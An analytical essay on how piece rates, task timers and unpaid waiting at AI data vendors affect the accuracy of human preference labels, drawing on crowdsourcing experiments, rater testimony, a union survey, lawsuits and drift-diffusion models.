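How well a piece rate works also depends on the size of the piece. In *Financial incentives and the performance of crowds* (2009), Mason and Watts paid some Mechanical Turk workers for every word they found in word puzzles and others only for each completed puzzle. Mao and colleagues report that workers put in more effort when they were paid only for completed puzzles.

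This is probably because the last few words in a puzzle are the hardest. A worker paid per word can find the easy ones and stop, but a worker paid per puzzle has to find them all to earn anything. A company could copy this by paying for a comparison only when the rater has also scored each answer, listed its errors and written a reason. Raters would then have to complete the whole form, but they could still fill it in carelessly. Software can check whether a worker found every word in a puzzle, but not whether a rater looked for errors before entering "none".

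Requirements like these can also bias the labels. If one verdict needs a longer explanation than another, a piece-rate rater earns more per hour by choosing the one with the shorter explanation. A company can avoid this by asking for the same amount of writing whichever answer wins.

### When pay depends on the verdict

In the planet experiment, workers paid per box drew 1.9 boxes per graph, compared with 1.3 for workers paid per minute, and more of their boxes were wrong. Mao and colleagues suggest that some may have honestly seen more dips, because nobody can be sure whether an ambiguous graph shows one.

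Professionals respond in a similar way. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, reports an experiment with 206 loan officers from Indian banks, who typically had ten years' experience. The officers reviewed real applications for small business loans that a bank had already processed, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Each session contained four loans that borrowers had repaid on schedule, one that had gone bad and one application that the bank had rejected. The officers didn't know this ratio.

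The researchers randomly varied pay between sessions. The baseline scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, 10 rupees for declining a loan and nothing for approving one that defaulted. A stricter scheme added a penalty for approving loans that defaulted. A volume scheme paid for every approval, whether or not the loan performed.

Under the volume scheme, officers approved more loans, but the loans were of lower quality on average. Profit per approved loan fell by up to 5% of the median loan, or about 14,000 rupees, compared with the baseline. Under the stricter scheme, profit per approved loan rose by up to 3.5%, with only a small drop in the number of loans approved.

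The researchers also measured how much effort officers put into screening applications. In some sessions, officers could read two of the nine sections of a file for free and had to pay 3 rupees for each of the others, out of an allowance of 108 rupees. This is close to the position of a piece-rate rater, who loses earning time with each extra check. Officers made more effort under the stricter scheme and less under the volume scheme. Delaying payment by three months reduced effort by between 5% and 14%. A company that rewards accurate raters at the end of a long project might see a similar drop.

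Officers on the volume scheme still did not approve everything, although doing so would have earned them the most for the least work. Cole and colleagues think the officers held back out of concern for their careers or reputations.

The volume scheme paid officers for approving loans, whereas a preference rater on an ordinary piece rate earns the same whichever answer wins. The study therefore doesn't show that paying per comparison would bias verdicts in one direction. The researchers also gave the officers only one task, screening, to keep the multitask problem out of the results. Judges did look harder when they were paid for correct decisions and penalized for incorrect ones, and that finding carries over to preference work. Banks can offer such pay because a borrower eventually repays or defaults, but many preference comparisons have no equivalent outcome.

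Loan officers also gave each application a credit score, which had no effect on their pay, and the researchers reminded them of this. Under the volume scheme they still inflated the scores by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The approved loans could therefore look safer than loans approved under a stricter scheme. Preference raters often score each answer separately before choosing between them. If something about their pay favours one kind of answer, the scores may shift along with the choice and appear to confirm it when a company checks the labels.

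### Whether higher pay buys better labels

Raising a piece rate gives raters reasons both to hurry and to take more care. If the rate goes from $5 to $10 per comparison, an extra minute of checking costs a rater who takes 15 minutes per comparison 67 cents in lost earnings instead of 33. But the rater now needs half as many comparisons to earn the same income, and has a better job to lose if the company finds careless work. A higher hourly wage also makes the job more worth keeping, but it doesn't increase the earnings lost to extra checking.

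The evidence on whether higher pay improves quality is mixed. Mason and Watts found that workers on Mechanical Turk completed more tasks when each one paid more, but did not do them any better. Mao and colleagues cite a study by Rogstadius and others with a similar result. In *DialCrowd 2.0*, Huynh, Chiang and colleagues (2022) list one study in which higher pay clearly improved data quality and another in which quality rose with pay up to a point and then fell. Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers questions from an IQ test and found that performance suffered when pay was too low or too high.

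Some of the disagreement may come from what workers compare their pay with. People seem to judge a task's worth partly by the price offered, so a worker who sees only the higher rate may not feel generously paid. A change in pay is easier to notice. Mao and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin, Chen and Sun in which the size of a performance payment made no difference by itself, but work improved when the payment was raised during a session and got worse when it was lowered. If preference raters react similarly, a pay cut mid-project could do more harm than a low rate from the start.

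The range of pay an experiment tests also matters. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the median Mechanical Turk worker earned $1.77 an hour, and the median worker in their own survey wouldn't take a task below $12. Results from an experiment that compares two very low rates may not generalize well to a preference rater on $20 an hour, let alone a doctor on $150.

Huang and colleagues surveyed workers in the United States and kept 148 of 207 responses after dropping those that were spam or incomplete. When asked what increased their effort, 73.0% of these workers chose bonuses and 49.3% chose higher pay. Some added that a bonus motivates them only if they trust the employer to pay it. The workers were reporting their own effort and have an interest in better pay, so their answers are weaker evidence than a measured change in accuracy.

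Huang and colleagues quote one worker who wrote that extremely high rates "cause rushing" because people try to finish as many tasks as possible before others take them. They add that high pay attracts spammers. They recommend paying around $15 an hour but not much more because, they argue, higher rates reduce quality, though they have little direct evidence for such a strong recommendation.

The worker's explanation is plausible, but it depends on the shared queue as much as on the pay. On Mechanical Turk, tasks go to whoever accepts them first, so a well-paid batch runs out quickly. A company that reserved 40 comparisons for each rater could pay the same high rate without making raters compete for tasks. The project Bianet's freelancer described was closer to Mechanical Turk.

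Selection could explain more of the conflicting results. In an invented example, a modest rate attracts 80 careful applicants and 20 careless ones, while a very high rate attracts 120 careful applicants and 180 careless ones. Without screening, the share of careful raters drops from 80% to 40%. If an entrance test admits 90% of careful applicants and 10% of careless ones, the share drops only from 97% to 86%, and the high rate brings in 50% more careful raters. The same pay rise could therefore ruin a dataset if raters aren't screened but do little damage if they are.

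Studies that advertise different rates reflect changes in who applies, while studies that assign pay after people have signed up reflect only changes in effort. Kosinski and colleagues found that groups of workers with high reputations outperformed groups with low ones, which suggests that who does the work matters a good deal. For specialist comparisons, who does the work probably matters more than effort. Most people can't judge two answers about drug interactions, however careful they are, and those who can have other ways to earn a living.

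### Chatbots as a way to save time

Using a chatbot saves raters far more time than skimming. At $5 per comparison, a rater who pastes two answers into a chatbot and submits its choice within a minute could earn up to $300 an hour. The chatbot can also write the required explanation.

A 2023 study by Veselovsky and others, cited by Huang and colleagues, estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarise a text. The estimate is three years old and comes from a writing task, where a chatbot saves the most typing. Chatbots have since become better and more familiar, which would raise the share, but employers have also had time to introduce bans and detection tools, which would lower it. The estimate suggests that many paid workers will use a chatbot when it saves them time, but it doesn't measure the current rate among preference raters.

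Chatbots also weaken the usual checks on quality. A good chatbot will answer most easy gold questions correctly. Raters who consult the same chatbot will agree, and a rater who consults it twice will often get the same verdict, so inter-rater agreement and self-consistency may rise. Huang and colleagues found that written answers were the easiest way to identify spam in their survey, but warned that this method would become less effective as text generators improved.

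Labels from raters who rely on a chatbot might not be worse. Huang and colleagues cite work in which ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers on some labelling tasks, and a chatbot could well beat a rater who reads only the first paragraph. But the developer would be paying human rates for a chatbot's labels while believing it had learned what people prefer. If the chatbot is biased towards long or confident answers, the labels of every rater who relies on it will share that bias.

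Hourly pay only partly reduces the temptation to let a chatbot decide. A rater who earns $20 an hour gains nothing by finishing a comparison in one minute and reporting one minute's work. But the rater can let the chatbot decide in one minute, leave the page open for another fourteen and report all fifteen. This lets the rater work less for the same pay, whereas a piece-rate rater would use the chatbot to earn more. The recorded time also looks like a careful rater's, so checking for unusually short times would no longer reveal the chatbot use.

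## Productivity quotas and task timers at AI data vendors

Many vendors give each task an estimated time, often called an average estimated time (AET), and track how closely raters keep to it to limit losses from idle raters. The estimate works as a task timer if the vendor stops paying when it runs out, and as a throughput target if the vendor disciplines raters who are slower on average. A five-minute estimate, for example, implies a target of twelve tasks an hour.

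Most public information about these limits comes from raters who spoke to journalists, a few internal documents, a union survey and court filings.

### Raters of Google's Bard in 2023

Google released the chatbot Bard in 2023. That January, Google's vendors began giving some of their search-result raters chatbot answers to rate instead. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating* summarises a report by Thomas Maxwell for Insider in which raters described the work. They produced preference labels by picking the better of two answers to a prompt, and had between 60 seconds and several minutes to do so. Some said they ended up guessing, especially on technical subjects, because they had no time to research the answers.

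In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, who rated for Google through the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". In June, Appen dismissed six raters, citing "business conditions". The Alphabet Workers Union (2023) filed charges against Google and Appen with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that the raters had lost their jobs for speaking publicly about working conditions. All six had their jobs back before the end of June.

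The firmest evidence from 2023 is *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report based on interviews and internal documents. According to the documents, raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, so this figure doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Six current workers said their workload had grown and that they judged answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws without special expertise.

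The guidelines required less checking than the topics might suggest. Raters had to check answers for inaccurate or misleading information, but only using what they already knew or could find in a quick web search. They did not need to do "a rigorous fact check" when rating helpfulness. In one example from the guidelines, an answer about Michael Jackson gave the wrong year for a film, which counted as a minor mistake.

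The short limits may therefore partly reflect what Google wanted the ratings to measure. A rater who missed a subtle error after a quick search may not have broken any rule. But the resulting label records which answer looked better after a brief check, and a reward model trained on such labels would learn to predict that judgment.

Google told Bloomberg that some of the workers who were worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation. This is a fair point, since judging tone takes less time than checking a dosage. Google also said that ratings "don't directly impact" its models' output, but preference labels usually affect an assistant indirectly, through a reward model. It said its suppliers, as the employers, set the working conditions. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg, and Accenture, another vendor, declined to comment on client work.

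In a September 2023 statement, Google rater Ed Stackhouse said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten minutes to verify (Stackhouse, *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, 2023). On the same day, lawmakers wrote to nine companies, including Google, OpenAI and Scale AI, about the treatment of data workers (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies*, 2023). They warned in the letter that workers might have little time to assess chatbot answers (Office of Sen. Edward Markey, 2023). These statements are less independent than they appear, because Stackhouse was also one of Bloomberg's sources and the lawmakers drew on published accounts.

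### Raters of Gemini in 2024 and 2025

GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi, supplies raters for Gemini. According to the Communications Workers of America, it employs some of them directly and others through at least seven subcontractors. A worker at one subcontractor, Digitive, described herself as "a factory worker for knowledge" and said she checked facts all day, with five minutes per task.

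Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, told the media outlet More Perfect Union that managers had instructed raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something. He said the managers wanted raters to finish in five minutes instead of spending an hour on research. If his account is right, some raters used Gemini on their managers' instructions, and some of the labels for Google's models reflect Gemini's judgement.

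In late 2024 Google also stopped encouraging raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked, and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. According to Android Authority, Google defended the change by saying it wants feedback on many aspects of an answer. A rater who knows no pharmacology can judge the layout of an answer about drug interactions. But when the rater must choose one of two such answers overall, the better-presented one has an advantage that may be unrelated to its medical accuracy.

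Raters at GlobalLogic may have had reason to keep quiet about their conditions. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint that workers there were illegally pressured not to discuss pay. A task lead named Levario said that GlobalLogic introduced a new policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. The Christian Science Monitor still found half a dozen people outside the union's campaign who said that working at GlobalLogic had been disheartening, though they complained about a lack of professional respect rather than timers.

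### A survey of US data workers

The largest collection of testimony on time limits comes from the Alphabet Workers Union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them, usually for about an hour. The respondents named 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. These were the main results on time and evaluation:

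| Survey finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Must meet estimated task times | 69% |
| Of these, say the estimates are often too short for accurate work | more than half |
| Skip or escalate tasks at least occasionally because the estimate is too short | more than 60% |
| Do so frequently every week | 33% |
| Find the standards for staying in good standing somewhat or very unclear | 86% |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
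| Receive pay while no tasks are available | 30% |
| Have experienced a suspension | 31% |

The percentages don't measure how common these conditions are across the industry. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and shared it through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. Other workers may not have answered for fear of breaking a nondisclosure agreement. The respondents included content writers and moderators as well as people who rate AI answers.

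Some of the percentages also come from small groups. About 110 respondents had to meet estimated times, so "more than half" of them could be as few as 56 people, spread over many vendors. That is enough people to show that the complaint isn't confined to one badly run project, but too few to compare vendors.

The union's summary overstates its data in places. The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) states that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks they aren't adequately trained for. This figure seems to count everyone who did not answer "never", including the 37% who answered "sometimes". Only 46% said it happened at least several times a week. The press release also claims that workers' lack of control over their work results in "higher-risk AI systems", but the survey only collected workers' opinions of their conditions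 and of AI, and didn't test any AI system.

### Platform work in 2026

The freelancer whom Bianet interviewed in 2026 worked for a leading AI laboratory through a platform that the article doesn't name. After her client cut the time per task and the workforce tripled, other people took new tasks within seconds. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks, and she left after a little over two months. This is one person's account, given under a false name because her contract has a confidentiality clause, but it closely matches what workers at other vendors told the union in 2025.

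In VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, contractors who analysed videos for a Mercor project called Musen describe reduced hours, lower pay and a sudden end to the work, but don't mention time limits. Such uncertainty could still affect how raters respond to a timer, since someone who expects a project to end soon has more reason to earn as much as possible while it lasts.

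### How an estimated task time works

Raters generally don't know how vendors estimate task times. Stackhouse said the times seemed random. The name "average estimated time" suggests that vendors start from how long earlier tasks took, but commercial pressure probably affects the estimates too. A Digitive worker recalled a manager of Google rating projects warning, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". The vendor had not yet won the project, so it may have been offering a faster team as part of its bid.

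A single time estimate often covers tasks of very different lengths. One Telus worker had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A former Outlier worker described a project with a five-minute average where some tasks required reading, grading and commenting on an essay-length text.

Capping paid time at a task's estimated length can underpay raters even when the estimate is right on average. Suppose a vendor pays for the time actually worked, up to an estimated 10 minutes per comparison. In a batch of ten comparisons, six need 6 minutes each and four need 16, for an average of 10. A rater who judges all ten properly works 100 minutes but is paid for only 76, because the minutes left over from the short comparisons don't carry over to the long ones. All 24 unpaid minutes are spent on the four long comparisons, and they reduce an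 advertised $20 an hour to $15.20.

The Telus worker described such a limit, under which ten minutes on a video earned five minutes' pay. Limits like this give raters much the same reason to hurry as a piece rate does. The former Outlier worker described a harsher rule on some projects, where a task expired at the maximum time and paid nothing. The table compares these rules for a task with a one-hour limit at $20 an hour.

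| Time taken | Ordinary hourly pay | Pay stops at the limit | Task expires at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | $16.67 | $16.67 | $16.67 |
| 60 minutes | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 70 minutes | $23.33 | $20.00 | $0 |

A rater who has spent 55 minutes on a task with a 60-minute limit may want another ten to check a doubtful claim. If pay stops at the limit, the rater works five of those minutes unpaid. If the task expires, the rater also loses the $18.33 already earned. Most people in that position would submit the verdict they already had.

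Slow raters may also lose access to work. Stackhouse said an automated system locked the accounts of raters who took too long, and that they could go days or weeks without paid work before anyone dealt with the problem. Google disputed workers' claims that an AI automatically flagged them for exceeding time targets, but also said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. In the union survey, 88% of those who had been suspended received no pay during the suspension, although vendors also suspend workers for reasons other than slowness.

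A lock-out can cost a rater far more than the overrun that caused it. At Stackhouse's $14.50 an hour and the survey's median of 29 paid hours a week, a one-week lock-out costs about $420. If seven extra minutes of checking raised the chance of that lock-out by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $4.20, more than twice the $1.69 the rater would normally earn in seven minutes.

A rater can release a task that needs more time than the timer allows, but Stackhouse said that too many releases could also trigger a lock-out. Submitting a quick judgement is then the safest choice unless someone checks it.

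Vendors do check some work. A Telus worker said the company scored raters every week on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker described a 97% accuracy requirement. Such checks give raters a reason to slow down, but mostly on tasks they think the vendor might check. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said a reviewer without it had marked down one of the worker's answers. Managers discouraged appeals and recommended raising the average by doing more good work. A rater in that position gains little by spending extra time on a correct but unexpected judgement.

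Unclear standards probably make the pressure worse. If raters don't know how slow is too slow, the safe response is to finish well under the estimated time. One Digitive contractor said that workers wondered whether they were ahead of their peers or about average, and that some drove themselves to burnout trying to stay ahead.

### Why a time limit can keep shrinking

If a vendor bases its next estimate of task time on recorded times, raters who hurry now will shorten later time limits. Limits could tighten this way without anyone deciding to make raters work faster, but the public accounts don't establish that any vendor updates its estimates like this.

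If raters always submit the same ten comparisons within a 10-minute limit, the six short ones still take 6 minutes each, but the four long ones take 10 minutes instead of 16. The recorded average falls from 10 minutes to 7.6. If the vendor keeps resetting the limit to the latest average, the next two averages are about 6.6 and 6.3 minutes. The limit keeps falling towards 6 minutes, which is enough for the short comparisons but little more than a third of the time the long ones need.

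Skipping makes the average fall faster. If raters skip all four long comparisons, the records include only the short ones, and the average immediately drops to 6 minutes. Most respondents to the union survey said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the estimate was too short. A vendor that leaves those tasks out of its average removes the best evidence that the estimate was wrong.

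Average task time can fall because raters have learned the guidelines, in which case a vendor could reasonably shorten the limit. It can also fall because raters are skimming, so the vendor has to check the labels before cutting the limit. The vendor could also set separate estimates for short and long comparisons, so that the short ones don't determine the time allowed for the long ones.

### What unpaid waiting adds

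In the survey, 85% of workers said vendors expect them to be on call when there are no tasks, and 26% spent more than eight hours a week waiting. Someone with the survey's median pay of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week who also waits eight hours without pay earns about $11.75 an hour overall. Only 22 respondents had worked out their hourly earnings with waiting time included, and 73% of them believed they had earned less than the minimum wage at some point.

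When few tasks are available, raters have less reason to hurry, and if pay stops at the time limit, they have a reason to use all the time allowed. But scarcity also gives them a reason to guess on a difficult task, such as a long comparison, because they get paid for it immediately and may wait an hour for another task if they release it. A Telus worker gave a similar reason for accepting disturbing material, saying that there might be no tasks left for anyone who opted out.

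### Lawsuits over unpaid time

The main legal dispute over this kind of pay concerns Scale AI, which owns Outlier. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) describes a class action that a former worker, Steve McKinney, filed in San Francisco. He alleged that the company recruited workers by promising $25 to $40 an hour, then used algorithms to reduce their pay, and that it misclassified them as independent contractors.

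US minimum wage and overtime laws protect employees but not independent contractors. Employers generally have to pay employees for all the time they work, even when a task takes longer than estimated. A contractor who agrees to a limit on paid time has a much weaker claim to pay for any time beyond it.

Scale AI disputed the claims that McKinney and other workers brought, but later agreed to settle for $12.5 million. Bianet dates the settlement to April 2026 and says it covers unpaid queue time, misclassification, screen monitoring and psychological harm. A San Francisco court has given it preliminary approval, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The settlement applies to people who worked as contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, so raters in other states gained nothing directly.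 Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the unpaid time was illegal.

Bianet also reports class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification against Surge AI, which owns DataAnnotation. If such cases forced vendors to pay for every minute worked, raters would no longer lose pay for exceeding a task's estimated time, but a vendor could still suspend them for being slow.

### From short limits to wrong labels

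The raters who told Insider that they guessed provide the most direct evidence that short time limits harm labels. Their claim is more believable because they were admitting to poor work, but they were also complaining about their conditions and had reason to stress the worst cases. Even an honest rater can't supply an error rate, because someone who has no time to check an answer about state law usually won't find out later whether their rating was right.

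Poor instructions, like short time limits, are a likely cause of bad labels. A fact checker in Florida told the union that poor instructions accounted for perhaps 75% of poor or unusable work, and described guidelines that changed three or four times in quick succession. This is one person's guess, but if it is roughly right, doubling the time limit would still leave most of the errors.

Vendors have not published error rates for labels made under different time limits, although some probably have the necessary records. Telus workers described weekly quality-control scores and a timer that records how long they spend on each task. A vendor with both could compare raters' scores on the same kinds of task before and after it shortened a limit. It would need to exclude new recruits, whose scores could lower the average even if the shorter limit had no effect. On the Bianet freelancer's project,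 for example, the workforce tripled at around the same time as the limit was shortened.

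## Speed against accuracy in a single comparison

The drift-diffusion model, psychologists' standard model of how much accuracy people lose when they decide faster, gives a rough idea of how a shorter timer affects the accuracy of preference labels. In the model, a rater choosing between answers A and B keeps a running tally of evidence, which starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. The tally drifts towards the better answer at a steady rate, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater picks A if the tally reaches an upper threshold first, and B if it first reaches a lower threshold the same distance from zero. The drift is faster when one answer is much better, and the thresholds are further from zero when the rater is more cautious.

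Two formulas follow, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give with the noise set to 1:

probability of choosing the better answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × threshold × drift / noise²))

average decision time = (threshold / drift) × tanh(threshold × drift / noise²)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. Suppose the noise is 1 and the evidence drifts towards the better answer at 0.5 units a minute. A rater with a threshold of 2 chooses correctly 88% of the time and takes about three minutes on average. With a threshold of 1, the same rater is right 73% of the time and takes 55 seconds on average. Halving the threshold therefore cuts the average time by 70% and lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points.

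A task timer lowers the threshold. Raters who know the clock will run out settle for less evidence, and raters surprised by the deadline have to choose using the evidence tallied so far. For any fixed threshold, the first formula is the Bradley-Terry model, so raising the threshold has the same effect as raising effort in the effort-as-temperature model.

In theory, letting raters decide when to stop is efficient. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026), which uses the model to rate players, cites a proof that, under standard assumptions, stopping once the evidence reaches a threshold achieves a given error rate in the shortest average time. If the careful rater in the example had to look at every pair for exactly three minutes before choosing, accuracy would be about 81% instead of 88%. A rater who can stop early when the evidence is clear has more time for comparisons where it is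 mixed.

The model also includes a delay for taking in the options before any evidence accumulates. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that this delay is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the text in language tasks. Reading a thousand words takes around four minutes, so for many preference labels the delay is probably longer than the decision. Finding a factual error depends on whether the rater reaches the sentence that contains it, so the model better describes a rater weighing two answers after reading them than one searching for a mistake.

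### Why a speed cut-off misclassifies raters

The formulas give these average times and accuracies for a careful rater with a threshold of 2 and a hasty one with a threshold of 1, leaving out reading time:

| Pair | Careful rater | Hasty rater |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious (drift 2) | 60 seconds, over 99.9% correct | 29 seconds, 98% correct |
| Moderate (drift 0.5) | 183 seconds, 88% correct | 55 seconds, 73% correct |
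| Close (drift 0.1) | 237 seconds, 60% correct | 60 seconds, 55% correct |

The careful rater takes a minute on an obvious pair, the same time the hasty rater takes on a close one. A company that rejected every label made in under 90 seconds would throw out many of the most reliable labels in the table and keep most of the careful rater's labels on close pairs, which are little better than guesses. The rule would also make a rater who received a batch of easy pairs look careless.

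Slower raters are more accurate on any given pair, but each rater's slower answers tend to be less accurate because they are on harder pairs. The two effects partly cancel in a dataset that mixes raters and pairs. In *Much Ado About Time*, Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers which of a list of actions appeared in short videos. Workers who took longer tended to find more of the actions that were present, but the correlation was 0.227, so time accounted for only about 5% of the variation. The correlation between time and the share of a worker's ticks that were correct was 0.036, which is close to zero.

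Comparing raters on the same pairs is fairer, because the hasty rater is faster in every row of the table. A rater could still be fast because of skill, so the company would also need to check accuracy on gold questions before concluding that a fast rater was careless.

### Response times as information about preferences

Several research groups use response times for a different purpose, which is to learn how strongly a rater prefers an answer. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and the noise is 1, the two formulas combine into a simple one:

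drift / threshold = average choice / average decision time

Decision times help most when preferences are strong. The careful rater chooses the better answer 98% of the time when the drift is 1 and over 99.9% of the time when it is 2. Distinguishing these two cases by choices alone would take more than a hundred labels. But the average decision time drops from 116 seconds to 60, which is much easier to notice.

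Li and colleagues used this formula in a system that presents a person with a series of questions within a fixed total time and then identifies the option they like best. They took three existing datasets of human choices and response times, fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated further answers. Using response times as well as choices consistently reduced errors. The times helped when preferences were strong but added little when they were weak. Because the simulated answers followed the drift-diffusion model, the test couldn't show what happens when real people's answers don't.

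Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to reward models built from neural networks. Their training method starts with rough estimates of the score gap and the expected response time, then corrects for the errors in both. In a test with Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, the method predicted scores more accurately than training on choices alone. However, the researchers used only the images from the dataset and simulated both the choices and the response times.

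Real response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how complex the task is. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, therefore compare times only within a group of similar labels, such as those from one rater. Their method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. With simulated times, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Their language-model experiment used agreement between raters, not response time, as the sign of a strong preference.

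Two papers from May 2026 use response times to handle raters with different preferences. Suppose half the raters strongly prefer A, with a drift of 4, and half mildly prefer B, with a drift of 1 in the other direction. With a threshold of 1, A wins only 56% of the votes, which looks like near-indifference even though the average preference for A is strong. Raters who prefer A take 15 seconds on average and those who prefer B take 46, and this difference shows that the preference for A is stronger. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that a method based on this idea converges to the true average preference even if every rater is anonymous and gives only one label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses response times to adapt a reward model to new kinds of rater, and assumes that everyone has the same threshold.

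That assumption is weakest for paid work, because piece rates and task timers change the threshold. On the moderate pair, the formula gives 0.25 for the careful rater and 0.5 for the hasty one, so the hasty rater's preference looks twice as strong even though that rater makes more mistakes. Someone who always picks the longer answer within five seconds appears to have an overwhelming preference for length. Li and colleagues acknowledge that reliable times may be hard to get from crowdsourced workers, whose focus varies. Comparing times within one rater removes lasting differences in pace, but the comparison stops being valid if the company shortens the timer halfway through, so developers would also have to group the labels by time limit.

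People collecting preference labels could also simply ask how strong each preference is, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated "much better" labels more reliably than other labels.

### Experiments with time limits

The best experiments on time limits come from search relevance, where raters decide whether a document is relevant to a search topic. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) concluded that time limits improve these judgements and that 25 to 30 seconds per document works best. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the paper's four experiments in detail, and they support short limits less strongly than the conclusion suggests.

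In the first experiment, workers in the United States and India judged news documents with no time limit. Half of the judgements took 13 seconds or less. Agreement with expert labels was highest for judgements that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds and lower for faster and slower ones. A majority vote of five workers agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.50 in the United States and 0.47 in India.

The second experiment cut the time per document from 30 seconds to 15, then 7, then 3. Among US workers, kappa was 0.43, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.39, respectively. The 30-second score may be low because those documents always came first, while workers were still learning the task. Practice probably raised the 3-second score, since workers had the most experience by then.

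The third experiment is a cleaner test because it used the same documents as the first and kept the limit constant for each worker. Averaged over both countries, kappa was 0.48 with a 30-second limit and 0.50 with a 15-second limit. Workers without a limit had done about equally well, so the limits saved time without much effect on quality.

The fourth experiment produced the largest improvement. Maddalena allotted each document 150 seconds of total viewing time and divided it among different numbers of workers. Each worker saw the document for a set time and couldn't move on early.

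| Seconds per label | Labels per document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 7.9 | 19 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 13.7 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 21.5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 37.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Kappa fluctuates between neighbouring rows, so the exact peak shouldn't be given much weight. More importantly, the 30-second limit was over twice the median time that workers had chosen for themselves, so most of them looked at the document for longer under the limit. The improvement from 0.50 to 0.61 among US workers is therefore better evidence for a minimum viewing time than for a deadline. The drift-diffusion model supports self-paced work only if the rater wants as much accuracy as the employer does, and these workers probably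 wanted less. The compared groups also came from separate experiments, so differences between the workers could explain part of the improvement.

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) describes a more controlled study in a university laboratory. Each of 48 participants, nearly all students, judged 120 documents, 40 under each of three time limits. Half the documents appeared in full and half as paragraph-long excerpts.

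| | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time used | 9.0 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Relevant documents accepted | 68% | 64% | 64% |
| Irrelevant documents accepted | 30% | 26% | 23% |

The small difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in wrongly accepted documents was statistically significant. Participants in a hurry were more likely to accept documents when unsure. They also accepted slightly more of the relevant ones, which partly offset the extra errors, so the shortest limit would have seemed almost harmless from average accuracy alone.

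Participants also sped up when the limit fell from 60 seconds to 30, even though they had used only 17 seconds on average under the longer limit. The model predicts this if people choose a threshold before they start. This speedup also means that a company can't tell how much pressure a timer creates by counting how often raters run out of time.

Participants judged the excerpts in 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.9 for full documents, and were no less accurate. Shortening the material might therefore be better than shortening the time limit, although an excerpt from an AI answer could leave out the sentence with the mistake.

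These findings don't justify a 30-second limit for preference labels. A worker can often tell from a headline whether an article is about railway accidents, and Maddalena found no correlation between judging time and document length, which suggests that workers weren't reading every document through. A preference rater, however, has to read two answers and remember the first while reading the second. The more relevant finding is that hurrying can push many people's errors in the same direction. It might bias preference raters towards the answer that makes a better first impression, but these experiments didn't test that.

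### Several quick labels or one slow one

The strongest argument for quick labeling is that several quick labels can cost the same as one slow label. If three quick raters are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), just below a single slow label with 80% accuracy. With five such raters, the majority vote is right 83.7% of the time, so five quick labels are the better choice if together they cost no more than the slow one.

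In the drift-diffusion example, the careful rater takes about as long to label one moderate pair as the hasty rater takes to label three. The majority vote of three hasty labels is right 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the single careful label.

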